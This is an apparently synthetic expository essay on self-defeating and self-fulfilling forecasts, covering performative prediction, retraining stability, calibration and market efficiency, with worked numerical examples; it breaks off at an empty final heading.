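# Self-defeating forecasts when many actors act on the same AI predictions

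## What it means for a forecast to defeat itself

A self-defeating forecast becomes false, or less accurate, because people act on it. For example, at five o'clock a navigation app shows thousands of drivers a forecast that the bridge out of town will be clear for the next hour. Drivers who had planned to take the tunnel head for the bridge instead, and by half past five they are queuing on it. The app's data were good, and the forecast would have come true if nobody had seen it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes the same effect, in which drivers switch to a route because a service predicts light traffic there, and the traffic grows.

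How badly the forecast fails depends on how many drivers follow it. Suppose that 10,000 drivers leave town in that hour, 3,000 of them normally by the bridge and 7,000 by the tunnel, and that the bridge flows freely up to 4,000 cars. Let φ be the adoption share, the fraction of actors who act on the forecast or use the model behind it, and assume that app users are spread evenly over both routes and always follow the app. Then 7,000φ drivers switch, and the bridge carries 3,000 + 7,000φ cars. At φ = 5%, it carries 3,350 cars, so the forecast is right and 350 drivers get home early. At φ = 40%, it carries 5,800, and the same forecast is badly wrong. The forecast fails once φ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%, so a company that tested the app on a few hundred drivers would have seen it work very well.

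A forecast is public if it reaches people whose actions can change the outcome, and private otherwise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew this distinction in 1954. It has little to do with secrecy. The predicted date of an eclipse is a private forecast even if every newspaper prints it, because no reader can change when the eclipse happens. A confidential memo on next year's inflation becomes a public forecast once the governor of the central bank reads it, since the governor can influence inflation.

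A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, which means it becomes true, or more accurate, because people act on it. The best-known example comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932, the Last National, that was rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queued to take their money out, and the withdrawals ruined the bank.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to what they expect of each other. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, which makes expectations self-defeating. If drivers each take a bridge because they expect everyone else to avoid it, the bridge fills up. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as when depositors who expect a bank run withdraw their own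 money and help cause one, so their expectations are self-fulfilling. The labels describe situations more than characters, since the same person can be a hermit on the road and a tracker at the bank. The outcome also depends on whether people believe the forecast completely or only partly.

### Three losses

When people complain that a forecast has stopped working, they may mean any of three problems, each with a different remedy. The forecast may no longer be accurate, it may no longer give them an advantage, or they may no longer be able to tell whether the forecaster is any good.

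A forecast loses accuracy when the outcome moves away from it, as on the bridge.

A forecast stops giving its user an advantage when rivals act on it too and compete the gain away. Suppose a model correctly values a share at $50 while the share trades at $40. If only one fund has the model, it buys at $40 and stands to make $10 a share. If a thousand funds receive the same estimate in the same minute, they bid against each other until the price is close to $50, and most of them pay nearly full value. The estimate is still correct, and the market price is now more accurate, which helps everyone who relies on prices and hurts only the funds that paid for the model. The funds' buying made the forecast that the share would reach $50 come true early, but it defeated the forecast that a buyer would earn 25%, which became false for almost every buyer.

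A traffic forecast can also lose its value to users while remaining accurate. If drivers keep switching between the bridge and the tunnel until both take 25 minutes, an app that forecasts 25 minutes for each is exactly right, but its users get home no sooner than anyone else.

The loss of testability is harder to see. It occurs when nobody can tell whether a warning was wrong or people heeded it. Lenel, Köster and Fritsche (2020), in *Futures Past*, a collection of essays on economic forecasting, mention the case of a predicted recession. The government takes measures against it, and the recession arrives later or not at all. There may have been no recession coming, or the measures may have stopped it. Finding out would require knowing what would have happened without the forecast, and simply comparing the forecast with the outcome shows a miss either way.

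Self-fulfilling forecasts are just as hard to test, because the outcome makes the forecaster look right. Merton observed that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along, although the bank in his example was solvent until the rumour spread. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a mistaken prediction that comes true produces no error signal, so neither a person nor a machine has any prompt to correct it.

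Experimenters can sometimes get around this by issuing a forecast they know has no basis. King and Mertens describe a 1968 study by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who picked about 20% of a school's pupils at random and told teachers that a test had predicted an intellectual "blooming" for them. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more in IQ than the rest. Because the names were random, the difference had to come from either chance or the teachers' belief in the forecast. A later review of research on teachers' expectations cautions against overstating the size of such effects. Researchers can't randomly assign recession forecasts to similar countries, so the forecasts that matter most to governments are among the hardest to test.

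### False forecasts and failed warnings

A warning that prevents the harm it predicts succeeds as advice, even though its forecast turns out to be false. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days; they repent, and the city is spared. The economist Ludwig von Mises made the general point in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that a forecast may prove mistaken because it leads people to act successfully to avoid the event, and that people often consult forecasters because they want to avoid bad events. If everyone instead ignores a flood warning and the flood comes on the predicted day, the forecast is correct but the warning has failed to prevent harm.

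Stating a warning's implied condition mostly resolves the puzzle. "The reservoir will be dry by August" normally means that it will be dry by then if people keep using water at the present rate. If residents cut their use and the water lasts until October, the forecast is false as worded, but the conditional version may well be true. To judge the warning as advice, one therefore needs to know not only the outcome but also whether the earlier rate of use would have emptied the reservoir by August, whether residents cut their use because of the warning, and what they gave up by doing so.

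Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes a 1936 paper in which Merton discussed the "self-defeating prediction", and gives the example of warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation. These warnings helped to spur breakthroughs in farm productivity, which then made the starvation unlikely. Whether the warnings helped is difficult to check, since plant breeders and farmers had plenty of other reasons to want bigger harvests.

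A forecast is "self-defeating" if it undermines its own accuracy, whether or not anyone is better off as a result. The people of Nineveh were better off, but the drivers on the bridge were not. If a town builds a costly wall against a flood that was never coming, it has acted on a false forecast and wasted its money, but the dry streets afterwards look the same as if the wall had worked.

### Morgenstern and Merton

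In 1866, the logician John Venn noted that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct, and King and Mertens trace the idea to him. The economist Oskar Morgenstern turned it into an argument against the profession of economic forecasting. He wrote his book on the subject, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, during a stay at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. The Harvard Economic Service was known at the time for an index built from three curves of economic data, though according to *Futures Past* its forecasters had come to rely more on the expectations and plans of manufacturers and bankers. The economists Fritsche and Döpke call Morgenstern's book the most consistent statement of the case that economic forecasts destroy themselves.

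Morgenstern made several arguments against economic forecasting and, according to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, contradicted himself. He argued that economic data came in samples too small and too mixed for the methods of probability, and that the mechanisms underlying prices were not regular enough to predict. He also argued that a forecast creates anticipations among consumers, whose reactions make it false. Only this third objection depends on publication, since the first two apply equally to a private forecast.

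To explain the reactions, Morgenstern used Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Professor Moriarty. Each tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, so every conclusion one reaches gives the other a reason to do something else. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes Morgenstern's conclusion that any widely accepted business forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He thought that more players made the problem worse. *Futures Past* also quotes him as writing that "every forecast must become true, otherwise it is entirely worthless". By that standard, a recession warning that prevented the recession would be worthless.

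Morgenstern had good grounds for saying that a widely accepted forecast changes what it predicts, but his conclusion of "doom" needed two further premises: that the change always leads away from the forecast, and that the forecaster cannot allow for it in advance. Bank runs contradict the first premise. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered the second premise in 1954 by proving that, under certain conditions, some forecast will still come true after it is published.

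The forecasting services failed to foresee the crash of October 1929, and the Harvard service closed in the aftermath. This gives Morgenstern's pessimism some support, but it fits his complaints about data and mechanisms better than his complaint about publication. The Harvard service had published no crash warning that readers could have defeated by acting on it.

In a 1948 essay, Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false conception come true. His definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the original belief to be false. In the wider sense, a forecast is also self-fulfilling if it was roughly right and people's reactions made it exactly right. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in such a way that it fails to come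 true, but he left it for discussion elsewhere. Other writers call it self-negating or self-destroying. Like Morgenstern, he drew a contrast with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He also recognised that the effect depends on the adoption share, though he did not use that term, when he wrote that a rumour ruins a bank "once believed by enough depositors".

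### What AI adds

Morgenstern was thinking of a central forecast about the whole economy, published in a bulletin. Machine learning usually works differently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model makes a separate prediction for each person, each prediction can change what that person does, and the changes add up. If one model sends similar routes to drivers across a large part of a city, its predictions act like a published forecast, even though the drivers don't think they are reading one, and they can all arrive within minutes. King and Mertens describe AI as enabling prediction "at unprecedented scale and scope".

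Having several suppliers gives some protection if their models make different mistakes. In the bridge example, suppose three companies each serve 10% of the drivers. One company's app alone would bring the load to 3,700 cars, which the bridge can carry. If all three models forecast a clear bridge at the same time, the load is 5,100 and the bridge jams, even though each company is well below the 14% at which problems start. φ therefore has to count everyone whose model gives the same answer, whichever company supplies it. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well make similar mistakes, but how similar they are in practice has to be measured.

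AI agents, programs that take actions as well as give answers, can also act on a forecast without a person deciding whether to. King and Mertens stress that a prediction has no effect until someone treats it as credible. People may do so because of the forecaster's reputation, wishful thinking or the sight of others relying on it, and sometimes only because the process they work in is designed to use the prediction. Human readers can doubt a forecast or delay acting on it, and some drivers will look at the river and decide for themselves. When software reroutes a fleet of vans as soon as a forecast arrives, its designers have decided in advance that every van will treat the forecast as credible. This probably makes reactions faster and more uniform. It need not make them worse, since designers could also have the software allow for the crowd that the forecast will draw.

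Automated predictions can also affect the data used to make later ones. King and Mertens discuss systems that predict where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there. Extra patrols in a district record more crime than officers otherwise would have, even if the amount of crime has not changed, so the prediction appears correct. If police feed those records back into the system, it will tend to rank the district high again, and the new records will seem to confirm the ranking.

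## When a published forecast can still come true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Simon, who studied elections, replied to Morgenstern. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate their result using a response function R, where R(p) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. A published forecast comes true if it is a fixed point, where R(p) = p. At least one fixed point exists if forecasts and outcomes share a bounded range and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

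The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. If forecasts and outcomes are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If the gap is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise the gap starts positive and ends negative, so by the intermediate value theorem, if it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a pencil puzzle in which nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many numbers at once, such as the prices of all the goods in a market.

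Simon addressed the problem that an election forecast can move votes, either towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Suppose that a candidate would get 58% of the vote after a forecast of a tie, and that she loses half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 58%, she will get 54%, but if the pollster publishes 55⅓%, she will get 55⅓% and the forecast will be correct.

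The theorem fails if the range of outcomes is unbounded. For example, if a rival always bids a dollar more than the published forecast of his bid, no forecast can be correct unless a fixed budget limits him. The theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are. There is exactly one if the outcome falls as the forecast rises, but there may be several if they rise together. In the case of Merton's bank, a forecast that few depositors will withdraw and a forecast that nearly all will could both come true, so the forecaster can't avoid influencing whether the bank survives.

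A forecast can change its target and still be accurate, though people often assume that it can't. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes this argument about disaster warnings. A reader commented that a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so some value normally remains right after people react to it. The reader made exceptions for cases where people's response jumps instead of changing gradually with the forecast, and for forecasts that have to name a category, such as the winner of an election.

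### A queue that responds to its forecast

A forecaster has to find the correct forecast as well as know that it exists. Suppose a passport office posts a forecast of p minutes for its lunchtime queue. The queue would last 30 minutes if the forecast put nobody off. A fraction φ of customers check the forecast, and more of them come another day when it shows a longer wait, so each forecast minute takes 2φ minutes off the queue. The response function is R(p) = 30 − 2φp, or zero where that would be negative. The forecast comes true when R(p) = p, which gives p = 30/(1 + 2φ). This is 20 minutes at φ = 0.25, 15 minutes at φ = 0.5 and 12 minutes at φ = 0.75.

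The office doesn't know R, so it posts the wait it measured the day before.

| φ | Correct forecast | What the office posts, day by day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75, 20.6, settling at 20 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 30, 0, 30, 0, without end |
| 0.75 | 12 | 13, 10.5, 14.25, 8.6, 17.1, 4.4, 23.4, 0, 30, 0, 30, without end |

The gap between the forecast and the correct forecast is multiplied by −2φ each day. At φ = 0.25 the gap halves and changes sign each day, so the forecast approaches the correct one. At φ = 0.5 the gap stays the same size. At φ = 0.75 it grows by half each day, and even an office whose forecast starts one minute off ends up alternating between no queue and half an hour.

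A naive forecasting method can therefore fail once enough people use it, even though a correct forecast still exists. As with the bridge, a small trial would mislead, because the method works when a quarter of customers use it and fails when half do. Someone who saw only the later results might agree with Morgenstern that the queue is unpredictable, although a forecast of 12 minutes would be right every day.

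A more cautious office could move its forecast only halfway toward the last outcome each time. At φ = 0.75, starting from 30, it would post 15, 11.25 and 12.19, and eventually settle at 12. But it would also be slower to notice other changes, such as a new passport rule that brings in more people.

All of this assumes that the response function does not change. Customers who have twice found a half-hour queue after a forecast of no wait will probably stop checking the forecast, which lowers φ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues that models this loss of trust after inaccurate predictions. In the passport office, it could push φ back below 0.5, where the naive method works again, at least until customers start checking the forecast again. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people's forecasts settle down in such conditions.

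### Models that retrain on their own effects

Using yesterday's queue as today's forecast is a very simple case of retraining, the usual remedy in machine learning when a model's data have changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field of that name, gives conditions under which retraining settles on a stable model when the model itself causes the change.

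They replaced the response function with a distribution map. A model's parameters θ are the numbers that determine what it predicts for every input. The map gives D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears when the model is in use. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. A customer with a high predicted risk may have to pay more interest, which makes default more likely, so the model affects outcomes. Customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer, so the model affects inputs too. In the map's basic form, the same model always produces the same distribution, however often the bank has used it before.

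A loss function measures how bad a prediction was, for instance by the squared error. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have had a lower average loss on the data that this model produced. A model is performatively optimal if its average loss on its own data is no higher than any other model's would be on the data that other model would produce. In the passport office, a forecast of exactly the right number of minutes is both stable and optimal, since it has no error to reduce. When the outcome is uncertain, the stable and optimal models often differ.

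For example, suppose a video platform shows a clip more prominently when it predicts that visitors will watch it. If it predicts a probability p, the true probability is 0.2 + 0.4p. The stable prediction is 1/3, because a third of visitors then watch, and its average squared error is 0.222. If the platform predicts 0 instead, it shows the clip less prominently and only 20% of visitors watch. That prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.2, because it has made visitors easier to predict. Repeated retraining would move the prediction to 20%, then 28%, then 31.2%, and back towards a third.

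Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits the data better, and steering pushes people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that come back never contradict the model. At the stable point, the platform's records show that it predicted a third of visitors would watch and that a third did, but not that another prediction would have scored better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable with data from that model alone, but can check whether it is optimal only by knowing how every other model would have done on the data that model would have produced.

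Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining, starting from any model, converges to a stable one if three constants satisfy a condition.

- ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The measure of shift is the earth mover's distance: if the distributions were heaps of soil, it would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting soil moved times distance.
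- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how much the slope of the loss (with respect to the parameters) can change when the data move by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is its minimum curvature. A loss with high γ is a steep-sided bowl, so that a small push barely moves its lowest point.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Moving the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which in turn moves the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. This condition makes εβ/γ less than 1, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that fraction, and the distance shrinks towards zero.

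If the passport office's loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1. The sensitivity ε is the slope of the response, 2φ, so the theorem's condition becomes φ < 0.5, the same threshold at which the naive method stopped working. In real applications, a developer usually knows the loss function, having chosen it, but can only learn ε by releasing models and watching what people do. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any of the three assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

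Past the threshold, a better procedure than retraining may still find the stable forecast. The passport office could post 15 minutes, see a queue of 7.5 minutes, conclude that 15 was too high, and keep halving the interval that contains the answer. This method works well only when the forecast is a single number. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model with many parameters is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by switching alone. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for a squared-error loss and a straight-line response. It concerns worst cases, so finding a stable forecast for a particular traffic or credit model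 may be much easier.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoided this difficulty by using many models instead of one. Their forecaster keeps every model from a long run of retraining and picks one at random for each prediction. They require the training method to have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time is eventually no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They proved that, however people respond to the predictions, the random mixture is then approximately stable, with an error that approaches zero as the run gets longer.

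Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is one method that qualifies for losses such as the squared error in the queue. At φ = 0.75, the passport office would post the average of every queue so far. Starting from 30, it posts 0, 15, 12.5 and 12.19, and approaches 12. Developers who keep their old data may therefore be getting some unplanned protection from feedback, although Farina and Perdomo guarantee only stability, and a stable mixture can still predict badly.

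### Several forecasters at once

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the retraining theorem to several forecasters whose models affect one another's data. One of their examples is a city with several mapping apps, each forecasting travel times that depend on the routes all of them recommend. They prove that simultaneous retraining converges if the squares of the forecasters' εβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. Each forecaster's ε here measures how far its data can move when any forecaster's model changes.

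Suppose that the passport office leaves forecasting to apps, each used by 20% of customers and each posting yesterday's wait as today's forecast. Narang and colleagues' combined figure is 0.4 with one app, 0.8 with two and 1.2 with three. The forecasts settle quickly with one app and slowly with two, but never with three. This happens even if the apps share no code, because they all measure the same queue and retrain on it. From the second day they all post the same number, so three apps have the same effect as one app with a 60% share. This is the bridge problem again, except that the apps retrain after each error and their forecasts still don't settle.

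Piliouras and Yu (2022) show in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that predictions can become chaotic instead of settling into a cycle. In their model, several agents predict the same outcome, and each agent's prediction lowers that outcome by λ times the prediction. λ is the agent's influence, which for a hedge fund could be the capital it trades with. After each round, every agent adjusts its model by a step that depends on a learning rate η. For any given set of influences, small enough learning rates bring all the agents to a stable point, which in this model is also optimal. But if the learning rate stays fixed and the total influence grows, the system passes what Piliouras and Yu call a carrying capacity and becomes chaotic. Two runs that start from slightly different predictions can then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and drift apart, so the predictions themselves can't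 be forecast far ahead.

In their simulations of a case with a stable point of 0.7, a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, the predictions never settled in 100 rounds. They stayed chaotic when the agents had only noisy estimates to learn from. By a calculation from their update rule, predictions near 0.7 stop converging to it at that learning rate once total influence passes about 8.5. Halving the learning rate would raise that limit to about 18, so nearby predictions would converge again at an influence of 14.

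If each new agent brings its own capital, adding agents increases their total influence, and Piliouras and Yu stress that enough agents will overwhelm any fixed amount of caution. In their proof, the system becomes chaotic because of this total influence, not because of rivalry. The agents start from the same model and learn at the same rate, so they behave like one big agent, and the theorem also covers a single agent with enough influence. It is unknown whether any real market is near its carrying capacity, since the theorem is about one learning rule in a simple linear model and Piliouras and Yu did not test it on market data.

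This chaos is consistent with the work of Farina and Perdomo, who extended their stability result to any number of forecasters with no limit on influence. Their guarantee for this kind of learning relies on steps that shrink over time, whereas Piliouras and Yu keep the learning rate fixed. The guarantee also concerns a mixture drawn from the whole history of joint predictions, which can be stable even when the predictions on a particular day are far off, so it is of little use to a trader who needs a good price forecast for Tuesday.

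### When no single number is right

Suppose a town puts up its flood barriers only if the forecast chance of a flood is above 50%. The chance of a flood is 80% without the barriers and 10% with them. No forecast can then be correct, because the true chance is 80% after any forecast of 50% or less and 10% after any higher forecast. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply here because the town's response jumps at 50%.

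Rules like this are common. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and cite Wisconsin data as showing a jump in graduation at the cutoff. They also describe an extreme case from the 2020 paper, in which the outcome is 0 after any forecast above ½ and 1 after any other. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes, starting from a forecast of 1, gives forecasts of 0, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching ½.

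A jump matters less when people have different cutoffs. If a thousand farmers each cover their crops at a different forecast chance of frost, between 20% and 80%, each farmer's decision is a jump but the total area covered changes almost smoothly. If they all leave the decision to the same software with a cutoff of 50%, the total jumps as well. So wide use of one model may both steepen the response and remove the continuity that the 1954 result depends on.

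*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising the published forecasts, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. Calibration means that among all the occasions when the forecast is 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. Perdomo proved a stronger version, multicalibration, in which this also holds within chosen groups of people. The forecasts may change outcomes in any way, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range and the forecasts don't alter the inputs.

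When there are no inputs, one of Perdomo's methods has the forecaster record each past error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast. For every candidate forecast p, the forecaster adds up those errors, giving more weight to past forecasts that were close to p, and publishes a p at which the sum is zero. If no such p exists, it publishes 1 when past outcomes have tended to exceed the forecasts, and 0 when they have tended to fall short. This works because the weights change smoothly with p, so the intermediate value theorem applies to the weighted sum. Perdomo therefore needs continuity only in the forecaster's own calculation, while Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed it in the public's response, which a forecaster can't control.

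If the forecaster publishes a forecast at which its past errors balance, the next error doesn't add to an existing bias, whichever way it goes. Accumulated errors therefore grow slowly, and the average miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. After the last round, the forecaster keeps the rules it used in all n rounds and picks one at random for each new case. This takes about as much computation as ordinary machine learning on data that don't react to the forecasts.

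In the flood town, a calibrated forecaster would publish 50% on four-sevenths of occasions and slightly above 50% on the rest. The town leaves its barriers in storage in the first case and puts them up in the second. It floods on half of all occasions, which matches the forecasts of about 50%. But the forecasts are calibrated only for readers who can't distinguish 50% from 50.01%. A reader who separated the two forecasts would find floods on 80% of occasions with the lower one and 10% of occasions with the higher one. Perdomo's guarantee covers tests that change smoothly with the forecast, but the town's decision rule changes abruptly just above 50%.

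The town would also be much safer with a dishonest forecaster who always published 51%, because the barriers would stay up and the chance of a flood would fall to 10%. The calibrated forecaster allows five times as many floods. Stating both chances, 80% without barriers and 10% with them, would be accurate and tell the town what it needs to know.

Perdomo himself warned that calibrated forecasts can be nearly worthless. In his example, if the forecaster publishes p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. Again no forecast is exactly right, though each is off by only one percentage point. Choosing at random, with equal odds, between 0.5 and a number just above it gives forecasts that pass every smooth test of calibration. Yet the forecast is always about 50% and the event happens about half the time, so the forecasts explain none of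 the variation in outcomes and do no better than saying "50%" every day. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes coded 0 or 1, is about 0.25, essentially the worst that any fixed forecast can get in this example. A forecast of 0 would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. A forecast of 1 would score the same, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

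Perdomo also proved that calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are stable in the sense used above, meaning that no alternative does better on the data they produce. This gives them some claim to be the best available, but in his example those data look like coin flips. To do better, the forecaster has to influence the outcome by announcing that the event is certain or impossible and relying on people to make it nearly so. Both announcements get the same Brier score, even if the event is a bank failure, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

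## Why shared predictions lose their value under competition

Competition can make an accurate forecast worthless to the people who have it. Suppose a share trades at $40 but is worth $50, and every purchase of 200,000 shares raises the price by $1. Buying 2 million shares brings the price to $50. The buyers pay $45 a share on average, so together they gain $10 million. If only one fund has the forecast, it keeps the whole gain. Ten funds get $1 million each, and a hundred get $100,000 each. If the supplier charges each fund $1.5 million for the forecast, no more than six funds can subscribe without losing money.

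Economists call a market informationally efficient if nobody can use the available information to earn an excess return, meaning more than the reward for the risk taken. Returns in such a market can still be partly predictable, because investors may demand higher returns in risky times, and because a pattern worth 0.3% per trade can last indefinitely if each trade costs 0.5%.

In *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), Timmermann and Granger argue that traders constantly search for predictable patterns and move prices when they try to profit from them. A stable pattern therefore "will self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors", though it can last until enough people find it. This makes market efficiency hard to test, because a researcher who looks for one stable pattern in thirty years of prices may be averaging over several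 that came and went. It also matters which methods traders had at the time. If a machine-learning method from 2020 would have made money in 1995, that doesn't show that the 1995 market was inefficient, since nobody could have used the method then.

*Elusive Return Predictability*, a paper on the same problem, calls the process "creative self-destruction" and links its speed to the strength of the signal and how long the opportunity lasts. A weak signal is hard for investors to find, and a brief opportunity may be gone before they can use it. AI tools that find weak patterns sooner would presumably speed up the process.

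Traders usually check a forecasting method with a backtest, which applies it to past prices. Those prices can't react to new orders, so a backtest leaves out the effect of many traders acting on the same forecast. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 80 studies that tested AI agents' trades in backtests, simulations or live markets. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. The survey also lists market impact and strategy decay among the field's open problems.

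### Paying for information that the price gives away

If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from collecting it, so nobody would pay to do so. But prices can reflect only information that somebody has collected. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) resolves this contradiction with a model in which prices reflect most of the information and leave just enough profit to pay the people who gather it.

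Traders in the model can hold a safe asset or a share. The share's payoff is the sum of two random parts, s and e. Anyone can learn s by paying c, but nobody can learn e in advance. A fraction φ of traders buy the information, and they all learn the same s, much as if they subscribed to the same forecasting model. The others see only the share price.

All traders have the same risk aversion a, meaning that each would pay about aV/2 dollars to get rid of a gamble with variance V. The number of shares on offer varies at random, and traders can't observe it. So when the price is high, uninformed traders can't be sure whether informed traders have had good news or few shares are for sale. But they know from long experience how prices and payoffs usually go together, so they can infer part of s from the price. When more traders know s, the price responds to it more strongly, and the others can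 infer more of it without paying.

Grossman and Stiglitz find how many traders buy s by comparing the expected satisfaction of those who buy it and those who don't. A trader who ends with wealth W has satisfaction −e^(−aW), which is negative and rises towards zero as W grows. Paying c, measured in end-of-period dollars, multiplies this by e^(ac), which makes it more negative. Knowing s multiplies its expected value by √(V₁/V₀), where V₁ is the variance of the payoff for someone who knows s and V₀ is the variance for someone who knows only the price. This factor is below 1, so it raises expected satisfaction towards zero.

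If some traders buy the information and others don't, both groups must do equally well, or people would switch. The cost and the benefit then cancel, so e^(ac) × √(V₁/V₀) = 1, which gives

V₀ = e^(2ac) × V₁.

At ac = 0.1, traders who rely on the price face 22% more variance than those who bought the information, but at ac = 0.01 they face only 2% more. Cheaper forecasts therefore give their buyers a smaller advantage over traders who rely on the price.

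The table shows one case of the model as c falls and a stays the same. In this case, s and e have equal variance, and supply is noisy enough that 20% of traders buy when ac = 0.1.

| ac | Extra variance without the information | Share of the variation in s that traders can infer from the price | Traders who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 78% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 6% | 94% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% | 74% |

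When ac is below about 0.006, everyone buys the information. Noisier supply makes the information more profitable, so more traders buy it. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that in this equilibrium the extra buying exactly offsets the added noise, so the price stays as informative as before. In the first row, doubling the typical swing in supply would raise the share of buyers from 20% to 40% and leave the other columns unchanged.

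Without noise, the model has no equilibrium, which is the impossibility in the paper's title. This result requires the information to be cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. If some traders buy it, the price reveals s completely, so each buyer would do better to stop paying and infer s from the price. If nobody buys it, the price contains no information about s, so any one trader would gain by buying it.

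Trading also dwindles as information becomes very cheap. In the model, people trade because they hold different beliefs, and once everyone knows s, their beliefs differ little. Adding markets makes the problem worse. Grossman and Stiglitz considered adding a bet that pays one dollar if the share does better than expected. Uninformed traders could then work out s from the two prices, under weak assumptions, and would have no reason to pay for it.

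The model covers a single share, normally distributed risks and traders who each ignore their own effect on the price. Grossman and Stiglitz stated their general claims as conjectures and proved them only for this case. They noted that the results are the same if s is an imperfect measurement of the payoff. The price would then reflect the measurement's errors as well as its information.

### Crowds that traders can't see

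In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders understand their market well enough to know what a given price implies. Stein (2009) argued in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that professional traders often lack this knowledge. In many strategies, which he calls "unanchored", a trader can't know how many others are entering the same trade at the same time.

Buying the $40 share is an anchored strategy, because a buyer who believes it is worth $50 will stop when the price gets there. Other funds might follow a rule to buy any share that has just jumped on good news, because other investors tend to react slowly. Suppose the news justifies a further rise of 4%, and each fund that follows the rule pushes the price up by 1%. If four funds follow it, the price ends at the right level and they gain about 2% on average. If eight follow it, they break even. If ten follow it, the price overshoots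 by 6 points and then falls back, and they lose about 1% on average. During the rise, each fund sees only that the price went up after good news, as it expected, so it can't tell whether three or nine other funds are following the same rule.

Crowding occurs when many actors take the same position because they follow the same or similar signals. Borrowed money makes it more dangerous. A fund that holds $5 of shares for every $1 of its own capital loses 30% of that capital when the shares fall by 6%. Its lenders may then force it to sell, which pushes the price down further and hurts every other fund with the same holdings. Stein notes that a fund has no reason to consider this harm to others when deciding how much to borrow, so funds can borrow too much and make a severe crash more likely. He suggests that capital regulation may help in some cases.

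If the ten funds all rent the same AI model, they are likely to buy on the same morning. The supplier could tell them how many customers it has, but not how many other funds use a rival's model that makes the same prediction.

### When the majority loses

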